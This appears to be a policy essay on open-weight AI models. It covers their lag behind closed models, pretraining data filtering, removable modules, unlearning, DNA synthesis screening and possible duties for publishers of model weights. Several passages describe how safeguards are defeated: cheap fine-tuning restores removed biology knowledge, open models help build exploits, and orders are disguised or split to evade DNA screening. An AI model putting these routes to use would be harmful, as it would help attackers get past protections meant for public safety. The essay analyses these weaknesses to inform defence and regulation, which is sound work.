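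### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May, and at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October.

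Government testers got similar results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The UK AI Security Institute found it four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US testing body, rated the model's cyber abilities about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It rated them well below those of the strongest closed US models.

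Some of these figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model keeps an ability out of general reach for only about that long. By around the end of 2026, an open model would match the hacking skills that Mythos 5 had in June. Open models can already do some of what Fable refuses to do. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

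Users may not even need to remove safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's own safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models CAISI compared it with.

### Open models after the June export order

The day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a very permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, treat all three announcements as responses to the restrictions and argue that denying other countries access to American models pushes them towards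 Chinese open ones.

A model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight, so the order can have influenced only when it was released and how it was advertised. The longer trend is better evidence of demand. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain more of it than export policy does. Still, foreign businesses that suddenly lost access to Fable 5 now have a good reason to keep a model on their own computers, where nobody else can switch it off.

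### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer that can't control how people use its model can try to publish one that lacks the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with dual-use biology filtered out.

The filter began with a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that are common in papers on dual-use biology. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of a smaller set used at the end. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents to the final set, which reduced the share removed to about 5 percent. The classifier needed less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

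The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the public version of this test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

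The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of dual-use biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also had no effect on them, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

An attacker can overcome this resistance for very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about $50 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle lasts only until somebody shares a suitable dataset, which later attackers can then use for free.

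Filtering also failed when the prompt included the abstract of the paper that answered the question. A model with web search could therefore look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can use such a search tool could often do without the model, although a novice may still need help understanding the results. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

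For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only when a vetted researcher is using it.

### Finer filters and removable parts

Removing whole documents from training data also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than these.

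Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. Developers usually publish these models openly. Models trained without viral proteins became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but getting the data would still be easy because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

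Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous subject, but in a part that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The output of a layer is then

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

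where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the core always stays on. Text about virology always trains the virology module but trains the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. To publish a model without virology, the developer deletes the module.

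Removing the modules came close to the results of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and one training run produced versions that would otherwise have needed five runs. The method also handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When half of the training data had no labels, the model without its modules kept much less of the unwanted knowledge than a filtered model did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with some loss of computing efficiency. However, Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the removed ability.

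Both methods require training a new model. Developers with a finished model have mostly tried unlearning, which adjusts its parameters to erase its knowledge of a subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods and one of their own, which moves the dangerous knowledge into new parts of the model and then removes those parts. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on the biology test, where guessing would score 25 percent.

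| Version of the model | Before further training | After 250 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Best unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removable parts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The middle row is strong evidence against unlearning, because ordinary training brought back most of the knowledge even though the researchers had left out the life sciences. The bottom row doesn't show how well a published model would resist a hostile user. Jin and colleagues put the removable parts back for the further training, so that those parts could absorb any dangerous knowledge, and then cut them out again. A developer can do this before publishing a model, but someone who downloads the published version doesn't have those parts.

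### Rare knowledge and general skill

All these methods require the developer to identify the text that teaches the unwanted ability. This is feasible for pathogen protocols because only a small share of documents contains the precise facts, and a model can't easily guess them from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering has worked for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language, which a model can produce without specific knowledge.

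If a developer filtered out all the training data that helps a model work out where a photo was taken, the model couldn't describe a street. Naming private people from their faces is closer to the biology case, because it depends on particular pairs of faces and names.

Exploit writing depends mostly on programming skill. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" and said that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. If improving a model's programming also improves its hacking, a developer can't expect to remove the ability by leaving out hacking documents. Jin and colleagues did reduce Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity test from 57.6 to 28.2 percent, but the test is multiple-choice, and a model could fail it and still find a flaw by reading the code. Roland and colleagues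 accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

### Checking the DNA order instead

When a model's developer can't stop an operation, someone else may be able to stop the next step. Someone with a protocol for building a virus still needs the virus's genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens orders doesn't need to know whether the customer used Claude, a modified open model or a textbook.

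In a typical screen, software cuts the ordered DNA sequence into short overlapping stretches and compares them with databases of known organisms and toxins. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce, because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. If the closest match is a listed pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews the order. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 letters, and an exact match of that length is almost never a coincidence. But harmless organisms share long stretches with their dangerous relatives, so a match alone doesn't prove that an order is dangerous.

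The company also checks the customer against sanctions and export lists, and confirms that the person and institution exist. If a sequence is suspicious, the company asks what the work is for and who approved it. This is another example of verified access, with the advantage that the company has a delivery address and several days to decide.

Tests have found serious gaps in screening. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had sent them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After the software makers updated their products, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. This test was done entirely on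 computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful. The MIT test is more worrying because it didn't require AI.

Rules were still weak in all three jurisdictions at the end of 2025:

- In the United States, a 2024 framework told institutions with federal research funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.
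- The UK published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it was voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and member states.

A buyer can look for a DNA company that doesn't screen orders, or split an order between several companies that don't share information about their orders, much as an attacker can split a forbidden task between unconnected accounts. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make DNA, and unless the machine itself screens, the regulator is in the same position as with open-weight models. Screening also can't stop someone from growing a pathogen from a natural sample. Even so, a law could require every seller and every machine to screen, and an inspector could test compliance by placing orders, while no inspector can do anything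 comparable for a model on a private computer.

Few of the other operations have such a step. An attacker doesn't need a supplier to use an exploit, and a stalker who has identified the balcony in the photo only has to go there.

### Duties for those who publish weights

The case for binding publishers starts with their inability to recall a model. A provider can repair a hosted system overnight, but a publisher can only replace the file on its own page, and earlier copies keep working. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also gives the opposing view of Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions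 more, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points to uses that no large company would serve, such as a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori and a phone model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves without a signal. The makers of these models asked nobody for permission. Their work is a strong argument against licensing all open models. But a duty tied to a narrower operation requires fewer publishers to act, so the argument is much weaker against a duty about pathogen protocols, which a cassava model can't write.

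The wording of the European Union's ban on sexual deepfakes could be adapted for such a duty. The ban requires measures that are "reasonable for the specific AI system", makes allowance for open-source releases, and takes into account misuse that needs no "significant technical modification". A similar rule for pathogens could require the publisher of a large general model to filter its training data and test the model before release. This seems reasonable, because O'Brien and colleagues' filter took little compute and did no measurable damage to other abilities.

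The last phrase causes more difficulty. Fine-tuning a filtered model takes some skill and a dataset, so it probably counts as a significant modification even though it costs less than $100. The publisher would then have met its duty even if anyone able to do the fine-tuning could recover the ability. That is tolerable for deepfakes, because most of the harm comes from large numbers of people who would never retrain a model, but a single capable person could start an epidemic. A pathogen rule might therefore need a stricter test, such as a minimum amount of fine-tuning that the safeguard must withstand, though on present evidence exceeding any realistic minimum would cost little.

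The same wording is not useful for exploit code, because nobody has shown how to remove a model's ability to write it without also making the model worse at ordinary programming. A publisher could comply with a strict duty only by not publishing its best models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers only closed models so far.

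A duty in one country also does little if people can download an equally good model from another. China regulates AI, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed its required filing by the end of 2025. But its rules apply to services offered to the public, and GLM-5.2's weak safeguards against exploit development suggest that the rules don't secure the protections Western governments most want in a published model. The US and the EU could pressure the sites that distribute weights, as the EU has done with app stores over nudify apps. That would make a forbidden model harder to find but would not affect copies people have already downloaded.
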